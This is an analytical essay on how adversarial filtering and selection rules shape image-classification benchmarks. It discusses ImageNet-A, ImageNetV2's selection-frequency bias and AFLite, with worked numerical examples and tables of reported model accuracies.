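Filtering also magnifies gains in accuracy. Suppose the second model improves and gets 100 of the shared misses right, with no other answers changed. Its accuracy on the pool rises by one point, to 77%. On the survivors it rises by 100/2,400, or 4.2 points, to 29.2%. The effect is larger when the filter model misses fewer images. If it had missed only 10% of the pool, the same improvement would add ten points on the survivors.

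Ordinary classifiers correctly label about 90% or more of the standard ImageNet pictures in these 200 classes, so the slope of at least 8 roughly matches this arithmetic. This is only a rough check, because ImageNet-A's photographs came from a different pool and passed a stricter filter.

If models broadly agree on which images are hard, that would explain the flat part of the curve. A weak model that misses 4,000 images in the pool will then miss nearly all of the 2,400 that survive the filter, and so will a better model that misses 3,000. Their accuracies on the pool differ by 10 points, but almost all of that difference comes from images the filter removed.

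### How much the shared errors prove

The example depends on differences between models, but Hendrycks and colleagues stress how much models have in common. Their retrained ResNet-50 and older designs such as AlexNet also scored only about 2%, so accidents in the training of the two filter networks explain very little of the drop.

Some of this agreement arises because the filter was strict. It removed even the images that the filtering network almost classified correctly, which another training run would be most likely to get right. The results are good evidence that networks share their worst failures, but they don't show how much the networks' more ordinary errors overlap.

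Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining 20%. It classified fewer than 2% of those images correctly, and its top five guesses included the correct class less than 5% of the time. So the images don't seem to share a few simple patterns that a ResNet-50 could learn from examples. But the training set averaged only about 30 images per class, so the experiment doesn't rule out that more such data would help.

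Most of the networks scoring near 2% were no more accurate than a ResNet-50 to begin with, which weakens the shared-error argument because the knee predicts low scores for them anyway. More accurate networks are more informative, and their scores vary widely. ResNet-101, a deeper version of the same design, scored 4.72%. Res2Net-50, which keeps the ResNet-50 layout but replaces its building blocks, scored 14.59%, and DeiT-small, a small vision transformer, scored about 19%.

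Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering "does not necessarily lead to harder distribution shifts". Many networks scored 2% on ImageNet-A, but the conclusion is about how quickly later models recover. The errors that networks share show that ImageNet-A doesn't merely record the quirks of one network. They don't refute the claim about later models, because a whole generation of classifiers can share a weakness that the next generation lacks.

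The test is still useful even though scores recovered quickly. The students' estimated accuracy of about 90% suggests that most of the photographs are recognizable, so a classifier that learns to recognize them has meaningfully improved. But a very low first score poorly predicted how long the problem would last.

### Image-text models above 90%

By 2025 the leading classifiers had learned from data outside ImageNet. Many were image-text models, which learn to give a picture and its caption similar numerical representations, using pairs mostly from the web. To classify a picture, such a model compares it with a short text for each class and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labeled examples of the test's classes.

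In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared their own models from Meta with other leading ones. The ImageNet column below again covers all 1,000 classes.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-B | 76.2% | 69.5% | 70.7% | 45.1% |
| SigLIP2-B | 78.2% | 71.4% | 73.6% | 55.0% |
| Perception Encoder B | 78.4% | 71.7% | 71.9% | 62.4% |
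| SigLIP2-L | 83.1% | 77.4% | 84.4% | 84.3% |
| Perception Encoder L | 83.5% | 77.9% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| DFN-H+ | 84.3% | 78.3% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| LiT-22B | 85.9% | 80.9% | 87.6% | 90.1% |
| CoCa | 86.3% | 80.7% | 82.7% | 90.2% |
| SigLIP2-g-opt | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder G | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% | 92.6% |

The largest Perception Encoder scored 92.6%, slightly above the estimate for the graduate students. It did better on ImageNet-A than on the ordinary validation images, though ImageNet-A is easier in one respect because it has 200 well-separated classes, while the full set includes 120 breeds of dog. These models still lose about five points or more on ImageNetV2, where models originally lost much less accuracy than on ImageNet-A. The pattern that Taori and colleagues saw in 2020 therefore continued with a very different kind of classifier.

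ImageNet-A still separates small models from large ones. Between the first row and the last, accuracy rises by 9 points on ImageNet, 11 on ImageNetV2, 18 on ObjectNet and 48 on ImageNet-A. Among the four models above 90%, however, scores on ImageNet-A span only 2.5 points, compared with 5.5 on ObjectNet. The best model leads SigLIP2-g-opt by about 160 photographs, not many more than the 127 that Li and colleagues set aside as unsuitable. The gap is too large to be sampling error alone, but problem images could account for a good part of it.

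The larger differences reflect general robustness for some pairs of models but not others. DFN-H+ is slightly more accurate than Perception Encoder L on ImageNet but trails it by 9 points on ImageNet-A and by 5 on ObjectNet, so it does worse on unfamiliar pictures in both the filtered and the unfiltered test. The smallest Perception Encoder and SigLIP2-B are almost level on ImageNet, and the Perception Encoder is 7 points ahead on ImageNet-A. But SigLIP2-B does better on ObjectNet and is 3 points ahead on both a set of artistic renditions and a set of sketches, so choosing by ImageNet-A alone would mean picking the wrong model for those pictures.

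Image resolution explains some of the differences. Bolya and colleagues report results for another large model, EVA 18B, whose accuracy rose by 0.1 points on ImageNet and 1.6 points on ImageNet-A when the input size increased from 224 to 336 pixels. This fits the earlier finding that the object is very small in many ImageNet-A photographs. The gain comes more from the extra image detail than from better resistance to misleading backgrounds.

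The training data make the scores even harder to interpret. The Perception Encoder learned from 5.4 billion image-text pairs, about 4,000 times the number of images in the ImageNet-1K training set. ImageNet-A is a distribution shift for a network trained on ImageNet, but it may be much less of one for a model that has seen billions of web pictures, including cows on beaches and alligators in water. The model may score higher because it has seen more kinds of images, without being any better at handling unfamiliar ones. Bolya and colleagues also tracked an average of six tests that included ImageNet-A while they tuned their training method, so ImageNet-A is no longer a fully independent test for their models.

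Researchers still use ImageNet-A. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) studies ways of adjusting CLIP, an earlier image-text model, to new images during testing, and includes ImageNet-A as a challenging test. The set is still challenging for small models, since the three smallest in the table misclassify 38% to 55% of the photographs.

Multimodal language models, which accept images and answer in text, are harder to place on this scale. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on ordinary validation images from 625 ImageNet classes. On the original labels, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored highest of the five at 76.4%. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, reached 90.1%.

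Scores depended heavily on how the question was asked. LLaVA-OneVision, another of the five, scored 43.4% when it had to choose from a list of all 1,000 class names, and 52.7% when Kisel and colleagues matched any answer outside the list to the nearest name on it. It scored 62.0% when it could answer freely and they matched its answer to a class afterwards. GPT-4o, by contrast, did better with the list. If ImageNet-A scores are similarly sensitive, the choice of format could change a score by more than any gap between the leading image-text models. A comparison between the two kinds of model would have to keep the format fixed and report the input resolution.

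### Swag and Humanity's Last Exam

Language tests filtered against models have also seen fast rises. On Swag, BERT raised the best score from 59% to 86% within two months.

The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam, a more recent case, collected expert-level questions and removed those that leading language models could already answer. Reported scores on the text-only questions rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 61.4% in September 2026, a slower rise than on Swag. But many of these questions are too hard for most people, while Swag and ImageNet-A were meant to be easy for humans.

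Filtering alone can't explain either rise. BERT was a new kind of language model that also improved results on many unfiltered tests, and language models changed a lot between early 2025 and late 2026. But filtering can lower the starting score and magnify later gains, as in the example with 10,000 images. To measure that effect, one could test the old and new models on a random sample of the questions from before filtering, and compare the gain on that sample with the gain on the questions that were kept.

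Taori and colleagues suggested running AFLite, an algorithm that removes the most predictable examples, with a ResNet-50 to see whether accuracy recovers as quickly with later models as it did on ImageNet-A.

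## ImageNetV2: how the selection rule changes the test distribution

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a test set meant to be as much like the original as possible. People decided which photographs to keep, but classifiers' top-1 accuracy was still 11 to 14 points lower than on the original test set. ImageNetV2 is a useful comparison for the filtered datasets because it turned out harder than intended even though no model chose its pictures.

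### Votes instead of model errors

Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether years of tuning on the same ImageNet validation images had produced classifiers that did well only on those images. They downloaded 208,145 candidate images from Flickr, the source of almost all the validation images. Most searches covered the year after ImageNet's collection ended, and some covered an additional year for classes with too few good pictures. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's own relevance ranking might rely on models trained on ImageNet.

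At least ten crowd workers then judged each candidate. A worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the definition of one class and ticked the pictures that showed that class. The share of workers who ticked a picture is its selection frequency, so a picture with seven ticks from ten workers has a selection frequency of 0.7. Each grid also included some of the original validation images, so the same workers provided selection frequencies for both old and new pictures.

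Workers selected images of some classes more often than others. Most African elephant images had selection frequencies between 0.8 and 1.0, while workers often confused "nail", the fastener, with fingernails. Recht and colleagues therefore matched the frequencies class by class for MatchedFrequency, the main version of the dataset. They sorted each class's validation images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images in roughly the same proportions. If 40% of a class's validation images fell between 0.6 and 0.8, four of its ten new images came from that bin.

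The researchers also built two easier versions from the same pool. Threshold0.7 has ten images per class with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and TopImages has the ten images per class with the highest selection frequency. They checked every image in all three versions and replaced the mislabeled ones.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy | Average change in top-5 accuracy |
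|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation images | 0.71 | – | – |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

Changing the selection rule moved average top-1 accuracy by about 14 points, even though the image source and the kind of label check stayed the same. That is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest of the tested convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. The first two rows are puzzling because workers accepted the MatchedFrequency images slightly more often than the original ones, yet classifiers did much worse on them.

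### The ranking of models barely changed

On MatchedFrequency, which is the version people usually mean by ImageNetV2, a straight line predicts a network's new accuracy from its old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

A network with 70% accuracy on the original images should get 57.5% on the new ones, and a network with 80% should get 68.6%. The networks that ranked first and fourth on the original images ranked third and first on the new ones, but both scored 72.2% on the new ones. ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both sets of images, and AlexNet ranked 64th on both.

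Recht and colleagues take this as evidence against overfitting to the validation set. If later models had gained accuracy only by adapting to those images, their advantage should have shrunk on new ones, but it grew slightly. The researchers acknowledge that the data are also consistent with a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by about the same amount.

They also offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each picture has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the picture right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

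accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A harder test set has a higher mean difficulty μ, which lowers every accuracy but doesn't change the ranking of the classifiers. Applying the inverse of Φ, the normal cumulative distribution function, to the accuracies puts the classifiers' results on any two test sets on a straight line. Recht and colleagues present this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

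In the same model, where only skill matters, two classifiers that are equally accurate on one test set must be equally accurate on every other. Filtering with a classifier breaks this rule because, unlike selection by votes, it also selects for one classifier's particular mistakes. This is how two equally accurate classifiers ended up 25 points apart in the earlier example.

### When equal scores hide unequal pictures

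*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the accuracy drop to the matching step. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would accept an image. The original images had already been screened for high agreement and the Flickr candidates had not, so the same score implies a different average acceptance rate in each group.

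Suppose there are only two kinds of picture, clear and doubtful. Workers accept a clear picture 90% of the time and a doubtful one 50% of the time. The original set has 800 clear and 200 doubtful pictures, and the candidate pool has 200 clear and 800 doubtful ones. Ten workers vote on each picture, and we match the pictures that get exactly eight votes. A clear picture has a 19.4% chance of getting eight votes, and a doubtful one has a 4.4% chance.

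| | Clear, with 8 votes | Doubtful, with 8 votes | Share clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 155 | 9 | 95% |
| Candidate pool | 39 | 35 | 53% |

The matched originals and candidates all have a selection frequency of 0.8, but nearly half of the candidates are doubtful pictures that reached it by chance. If ten more workers judged each picture, the originals would get an average of 8.8 votes and the candidates 7.1. A classifier that gets 80% of clear pictures and 50% of doubtful ones right would score about 78% on the matched originals and 66% on the matched candidates. The larger share of doubtful pictures among the candidates would cause this gap, but it would look like a failure to generalize.

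More votes reduce the problem. With 40 workers per picture, about 99% of the candidates with 32 votes would be clear. Engstrom and colleagues derive a general version for a simple case in which the true selection frequencies of the original images follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution and those of the candidates follow Beta(α, β). These are smooth curves between 0 and 1, the first shifted a little higher. With n votes per picture, the matched set then has the distribution

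n / (n + α + β) × original + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × candidates

For α = β = 2 and ten votes, the matched set is 71% like the original and 29% like the unscreened pool. With 40 votes, the unscreened pool's share falls to 9%, and it stays above zero for any finite number of votes.

Researchers can't detect the bias from the votes used for the matching. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. Those coins look the same as two-headed coins, and only more flips can distinguish them.

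Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes per picture for all of ImageNetV2 and part of the original validation set. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, which reversed the small lead that ImageNetV2 had in the first measurement. Both averages were higher than before, probably because they paid workers more and admitted only those with a good record. Selection frequency therefore depends on the workers as well as the picture. But the workers didn't know which set a picture came from, so a change of workers is unlikely to explain the gap between the sets.

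The bias also appears in the original votes. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per picture and held out the rest, the new set averaged 0.71 on the votes used for matching and 0.69 on the held-out votes. Cutting the votes from ten to five also widened the accuracy gap from about 12 points to 14, as expected if noise caused part of the gap.

### From 11.7 points to 3.6

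To estimate how much accuracy the bias cost, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted ImageNetV2 so that its selection frequencies matched those of the original images. In its simplest form, the calculation adds up over every possible number of votes k:

adjusted accuracy = Σₖ (accuracy on ImageNetV2 images with k votes) × (share of original images with k votes)

Adjusting for selection frequency with the 40 new votes reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still a noisy measure, so the researchers tried two corrections. The jackknife, which recomputes the result with one vote left out at a time and uses the change to estimate the bias, gave a drop of 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies, and of accuracy at each frequency, gave a drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points, compared with 11.7 ± 1.0 uncorrected. By this last estimate, the difference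 in selection frequency explains about 70% of the drop.

The exact figure depends on the fitted curves, but even the crudest of the three methods removes half of the drop. Two other biases could explain part of the rest. First, some workers select more images than others regardless of class, and the calculation ignores this. Second, two groups of workers approved the original images, one when ImageNet was built and one years later, but only the second group approved the new images.

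The correction also weakens one of the earlier findings. The slope of the line relating old and new accuracy falls from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so it is no longer clear that better models lose less accuracy on the new test set. There is still no sign that their advantage over weaker models shrinks.

### People did equally well on both sets

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, including all four creators of ImageNetV2, also bears on this dispute. Its experiments ended in January 2020, before Engstrom and colleagues published their study, so it is not a reply to them. The team compared classifiers with five of its own members, who had trained on the 1,000 classes. Each person labeled 1,000 images from the original validation set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. The team counted an answer as correct if it named any class that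 reviewers had accepted for the image, a measure called multi-label accuracy.

| | Original images | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| EfficientNet-B8 with AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| ResNeXt trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Most accurate person on the original images | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

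None of the five human labelers lost more than 0.9 points. A test with 1,000 images from each set could miss a true drop of about two points, but not a drop as large as the classifiers'. Taori and colleagues, who included three of ImageNetV2's creators, cite this result to support their assumption that an ideal classifier would have no substantial accuracy gap between the two sets.

The two studies are compatible. Engstrom and colleagues showed that ImageNetV2 has more pictures that crowd workers are unsure about, so the original accuracy drop was not a fair measure of how classifiers perform on new pictures of equal difficulty. Shankar and colleagues showed that trained people can still identify these pictures. A classifier that misclassifies them therefore has a real weakness, but it is a weakness on harder pictures, and it may also show up on the harder pictures in the original set.

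The size of the drop also depends on the scoring method. Classifiers lost 11 to 14 points in top-1 accuracy but only about 5 to 8 in multi-label accuracy, so several points of the top-1 drop came from answers that the reviewers considered right. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes part of the top-1 drop to ImageNetV2 having a larger share of pictures with several valid labels. Wrong labels could have a similar effect. These explanations probably overlap with the one based on selection frequency, because a picture crowded with objects may also get fewer votes for any one of them. Their contributions therefore can't simply be added up.

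### Finding out what a filter has changed

If a rule designed to preserve the distribution can shift it this much, a rule designed to keep images that a model misclassifies will shift it further. Matching one score also allows other properties to change. Recht and colleagues noticed that about half of the candidates chosen for "great white shark" were museum models or statues, which were less common among the validation images, and they replaced some by hand. If the filter model had learned to recognize sharks by the surrounding water, adversarial filtering would tend to select the same museum pictures, and accuracy would fall partly because the test contained fewer live sharks.

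A change in the mix of images can lower a classifier's score by itself. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of large objects and 50% of small ones. It scores 82% on a test set where 80% of the objects are large and 66% on one where 40% are, even though its accuracy at each size is the same. A model-based filter usually shifts the mix toward small objects and also keeps the hardest pictures of each size. To separate these effects, researchers can record object sizes before and after filtering and reweight the results, as Engstrom and colleagues did with votes. This works only for classifiers other than the filter model, which scores zero at every size.

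Class balance is the easiest property to check. ImageNetV2 has ten images per class. ImageNet-A has 80 dragonfly images, about twice its average of 37.5 per class, so the dragonfly class affects overall accuracy about twice as much as a class of average size. Averaging per-class accuracies removes this effect, but it doesn't correct for changes in the pictures within each class.

Poses and backgrounds take more work, because people have to annotate them. *ImageNet-X* (2022) had annotators mark how ImageNet validation images differed from typical images of their class, for instance in pose or background, and then selected one main difference per image. It also collected similar annotations for 12,000 training images and found similar distributions in the two sets. Annotating a filtered set and an unfiltered sample from the same pool in this way would show which kinds of picture the filter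 favors.

Human accuracy can help explain why classifiers do worse on pictures that pass the filter. If people do as well on these pictures as on an unfiltered sample, the filter has kept pictures that are hard for classifiers but still recognizable. If people do worse too, some of the classifiers' drop may come from pictures that are unclear to anyone. The test is most convincing when people don't know which pictures passed the filter, as in the shuffled comparison by Shankar and colleagues.

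Annotators can only record the attributes on their list. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) presents an automatic method that proposes differences between two sets of images in words, and applies it to ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The results led to the conjecture that time explains some of the drop in accuracy, since the newer photographs date from years when Instagram grew from 50 million users to 300 million. Recht and colleagues had expected time to have little effect because they searched a short period. Comparing accuracy on Flickr photographs from before and after July 2012, with selection frequencies matched using fresh votes, would test the conjecture directly.

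## AFLite on ImageNet: filtering out the predictable images

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite, which filters out predictable examples, to ImageNet itself. A drop in accuracy therefore can't come from a new source of photographs, as it could with ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2.

AFLite was first developed for language data. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it as an alternative to the filter used to build Swag, and it needs less computation. Swag's filter trains a new model in every round, while AFLite trains one large model at the start and only small classifiers after that. Earlier methods usually targeted a bias that researchers had already noticed, such as the reliance of ImageNet classifiers on texture. Le Bras and colleagues wanted a method that would also remove biases nobody had looked for.

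### From a score for the dataset to a score for each image

Before any filtering, a trained network turns every image into a list of numbers, called its features. These features, written Φ, stay fixed from then on. For a subset S of the dataset D, Le Bras and colleagues define the representation bias R as the best accuracy that simple classifiers can reach on images in S that they didn't train on, using only the features. AFLite looks for the subset with the lowest representation bias:

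minimize R(Φ, S, M) over all subsets S of D with |S| ≥ n

M is the family of permitted classifiers, usually linear ones. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. The minimum size n rules out sets too small to be useful, such as three images that are hard to classify.

To make R computable, the researchers work with an average accuracy instead of the best one. They choose a random part T of the subset, train a classifier on the rest, measure its accuracy on T, and average over many choices of T:

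R = E[ (1/|T|) × Σ c(i) over all images i in T ]

The term c(i) is 1 if the classifier labels image i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If all sets T of a given size are equally likely, any one image falls into T with probability |T|/|S|. We can therefore add up the contributions image by image:

R = Σ (|T|/|S|) × (1/|T|) × s(i) = (1/|S|) × Σ s(i), over all images i in S

The score s(i) is the probability that a classifier labels image i correctly when i was not in its training data. This is the image's predictability score, and the representation bias is simply the average score over the subset. (Le Bras and colleagues include the factor 1/|S| in the score when they derive it and drop it in the algorithm, which makes no difference to the ranking of the images.)

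AFLite removes the highest-scoring images in batches and recalculates the scores after each batch, because every removal changes the training data for the next classifiers and therefore the scores of the remaining images. This isn't guaranteed to produce the best subset, but finding that subset would require comparing an impossibly large number of them.

### One round with five photographs

The full procedure has five steps:

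1. Train a network on a small part of the data, and set that part aside for good. Use the network to compute features for all the other images.
2. Choose t of these images at random, train a linear classifier on their features, and record its predictions for the rest. Do this m times with different random choices.
3. Give each image its score, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions made for it.
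4. Remove the k images with the highest scores, but none with a score below a threshold τ.
5. Return to step 2 with the remaining images. Stop when n are left, or when fewer than k images reach the threshold.

Suppose a dataset has five photographs, and each classifier trains on three and predicts the other two. With one classifier for each of the ten possible splits, each photograph gets four predictions. The predictions below are invented.

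| Photograph | Label | Predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch on a flower, wings open | butterfly | butterfly 4 times | 1.00 |
| Chickadee on a branch | chickadee | chickadee 3 times, butterfly once | 0.75 |
| Monarch with folded wings | butterfly | butterfly twice, chickadee twice | 0.50 |
| Chickadee hanging upside down | chickadee | chickadee once, butterfly 3 times | 0.25 |
| Chickadee on a fence | butterfly (wrong) | chickadee 4 times | 0.00 |

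The classifiers are right 10 times out of 20, so the representation bias is 0.50, which is also the average of the five scores. With k = 2 and τ = 0.75, AFLite removes the first two photographs. The other three scores average 0.25, but they could change in the next round because the classifiers will be trained without the two clearest examples.

Two of the three images left after filtering show an animal in a less usual position, and the third is mislabeled. As with the cows on grass, we can't tell from the scores whether the classifiers recognized the first photograph by the butterfly's wings or by the flower.

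Recalculating the scores makes the filter stricter. Le Bras and colleagues tested this on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. When they removed the most predictable pairs in a single pass with a single model, the language model RoBERTa scored 72.1% on those that remained, compared with 62.6% on an equally large set filtered by AFLite.

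### A planted cue that AFLite could find

To check that AFLite removes spurious cues, Le Bras and colleagues made artificial datasets with a known cue. The data were points in two concentric circular regions, one for each class. No straight line can separate these regions, so a linear classifier does poorly on them. A support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which allows curved boundaries, separates them well.

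The researchers then gave 75% of the points in each class extra features that revealed the class, and gave the other points random noise instead. With the extra features, a linear classifier could do well without using the points' positions. They repeated the test with the classes at four distances from each other.

| Separation of the classes | Linear, before filtering | Linear, after | Nonlinear, before | Nonlinear, after |
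|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83.5% | 50.7% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| 0.7 | 74.3% | 52.4% | 89.9% | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 74.3% | 53.1% | 87.6% | 77.8% |
| 0.4 | 75.4% | 53.4% | 83.8% | 70.7% |

Guessing between two classes gives about 50% accuracy, so the linear classifier had almost nothing left to use after filtering. The nonlinear model still did much better than guessing. AFLite had therefore removed most of a cue without any information about what the cue was, and a suitable model could still solve the remaining task.

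The nonlinear model's accuracy also fell, by 6.3 points at the widest separation and by 13.1 at the narrowest. Some of this loss is expected, because the planted cue had helped that model too. But the filter may also have kept points that were harder to classify by position. Comparing the filtered data with an equally large random sample of points that never had the cue would help separate these effects.

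Filtering is also easier in this experiment than with photographs. Position was nearly useless to a linear classifier, so its reliable predictions came from the planted cue. By design, "predictable" and "spurious" mean almost the same thing in these data. In the ImageNet experiment, the features come from a network trained to recognize the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the last layer of such a network is a linear classifier. A linear classifier that uses these features can therefore use everything the network has learned about wings and beaks, along with anything it has learned about flowers.

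Wrong labels may also behave differently in the two settings. At the widest separation, the researchers had flipped the labels of some points that carried the cue, and AFLite removed most of them, probably because the cue still agreed with the flipped label and made them easy to predict. A mislabeled photograph in ImageNet usually has no such cue for the wrong label, so AFLite would tend to give it a low score and keep it, like the chickadee on the fence.

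### Filtering ImageNet down to 40%

For ImageNet, Le Bras and colleagues trained an EfficientNet-B7 from scratch on a fixed 20% of the training images, then used it to extract 2,560 features from each of the other roughly 1.02 million images. In each round, they trained 64 linear classifiers on 32,700 images each (about 33 per class) and tested them on the rest, so each image got about 62 predictions in the first round. They then removed the 33,600 most predictable images, without using a score threshold, and started the next round.

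The paper gives two different stopping points. According to the main text, filtering stopped at 40% of ImageNet, or about 512,000 images, but the appendix gives n = 640,000, which is half of ImageNet. The difference matters because the researchers compared the filtered data with a random 40% of ImageNet. If the filtered set had 640,000 images, models trained on it had 25% more data than models trained on the random set, and the comparison would understate how much filtering lowered accuracy.

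They trained eight networks on each version of the data.

| Network | All training data | Random 40% | Filtered by AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.3% | 69.6% | 50.2% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | 75.1% | 57.3% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7% | 78.6% | 62.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.4% | 65.9% | 46.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.1% | 70.1% | 52.2% |
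| ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 53.3% |

EfficientNet-B7 scored 20.9 points lower with the filtered data than with the full data, and ResNet-50 scored 29.1 points lower. Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training images as well as the validation images, so the networks in the last column differ from those in the first in both their training and test data. The drops therefore don't measure only the extra difficulty of the filtered test images.

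Training on the random subset shows how much accuracy a network loses from having less data. EfficientNet-B7 loses 5.6 points this way, which leaves 15.3 points attributable to the filter. ResNet-50 loses 10.3 points, which leaves 18.8. The EfficientNets made the same number of passes through the data regardless of its size, so they trained for fewer steps on the smaller dataset, and the 5.6 points include the effect of this shorter training.

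The ResNet scores in the first column are higher than usual. ResNet-50 and ResNet-34 score 79.2% and 78.4% there, but they usually score 76.1% and 73.3% on ImageNet, according to Taori and colleagues. If the two models were trained with a better recipe for the first column than for the other columns, the drop on the random subset would partly reflect that difference.

The remaining 15.3 points for EfficientNet-B7 still combine two effects. The filtered test images may be harder, and a network trained on few ordinary photographs may have learned less. The table appears to cover only three of the six possible combinations of three training sets and two test sets. The most useful missing number is the accuracy of a network trained on all of ImageNet and tested on the filtered validation images, which would isolate the difficulty of those images for a normally trained network. The paper also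 doesn't report exactly how the researchers filtered the validation images or how many remained.

Even with that missing number, we couldn't tell what made the removed images easy. For example, if we took the validation images that EfficientNet-B7 gets right and removed 25,000 of them only because they were in sharp focus, its accuracy on the rest of the validation set would be 68.8%, down from 84.4% on the full set.

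Filtering did not change the ranking of the eight networks, as the last two columns show, and EfficientNet-B7 comes first even though its features guided the filtering. On ImageNet-A, by contrast, the models used for filtering score zero. One reason for the difference is that AFLite removed only about half of the images it considered and kept many that the networks could classify. The gaps between networks did grow, with EfficientNet-B7's lead over ResNet-34 rising from 12.9 points on the random subset to 16.6 on the filtered data.

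### Is the filtered set a more accurate benchmark?

Le Bras and colleagues write that the images AFLite keeps are "a more accurate benchmark" for image classification. They support this with pictures from two classes, monarch butterflies and chickadees. The removed images look much alike, while the kept ones include a cocoon and birds in unusual poses. The kept images also have less similar EfficientNet-B7 features.

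Two classes are a small sample, and the comparison of features is partly circular. An image is easy for linear classifiers to label when its features lie close to those of many other images with the same label. AFLite removes such images first, so the remaining images tend to be spread out in those same features. Measuring the variety with a different network, or asking people to judge it, would be a better check.

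The full validation set gives a better estimate of how often a classifier will be right on the kind of photograph in ImageNet, because unusual images such as cocoons are rare in it. The filtered set could be better for measuring performance on unusual photographs, but if a classifier got worse at recognizing ordinary chickadees, its score on the filtered set would hardly change. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) raises this objection for language tests, where adversarial filtering can remove every example that tests a necessary skill because the filter model already has that skill.

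The last column of the table also doesn't measure robustness to a distribution shift. The researchers filtered the training and test images by the same standard, and they stress that the two sets keep the same distribution. Odd poses in the test images, for example, wouldn't be new to a network trained on odd poses.

The researchers measured human accuracy only for language, on SNLI.

| SNLI | Before filtering | After filtering | Drop |
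|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% | 10.3 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 62.6% | 30.0 |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0% | 48.5% | 23.5 |

Le Bras and colleagues calculated the human scores from the five labels that annotators had originally given each pair. On the filtered pairs, people's error rate almost doubled, from 11.9% to 22.2%, while RoBERTa's rose fivefold, from 7.4% to 37.4%. Using a random training set the same size as the filtered one raised RoBERTa's error rate by only 4.3 points.

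The last row of the SNLI results is the best evidence that AFLite removes spurious cues. A model that sees only the second sentence can't know how it relates to the first, so any accuracy beyond guessing comes from cues in the wording. RoBERTa's accuracy with only the second sentence fell a lot after filtering. It is unclear how much of the remaining accuracy comes from such cues, because the filtered data have many more neutral pairs than contradictions. A model could therefore beat the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three equally common labels by favoring "neutral".

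Le Bras and colleagues ran no such test on ImageNet. An equivalent test would cover the object in each photograph and measure how often a classifier can still name it from the background. If AFLite filtering reduced that accuracy much more than it reduced accuracy on the objects alone, the filter would be removing misleading backgrounds in particular. To measure human difficulty, one could use the method from *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023), which flashes a picture and finds the shortest viewing time at which people can classify the object.

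### Predictable is not the same as spurious

Other researchers have adopted AFLite's central assumption. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) applies AFLite to questions about the order of events, on the reasoning that examples a shallow linear model classifies correctly would contain artifacts. It removed every example with a score above 0.8. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) likewise describes adversarial filtering as removing easy examples to get rid of spurious cues. Le Bras and colleagues are more careful and concede that AFLite may also remove "genuinely easy examples".

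AFLite's objective rewards a subset for having labels that the features can't predict, whether the removed images were predictable from their backgrounds or from the objects. Taken literally, the ideal solution would be a set of images with random labels. No classifier could beat guessing on them, so their representation bias would be about as low as it can get, but they would be worthless as a test. ImageNet has too few wrong labels for AFLite to produce such a set, but the objective does favor keeping the mislabeled images.

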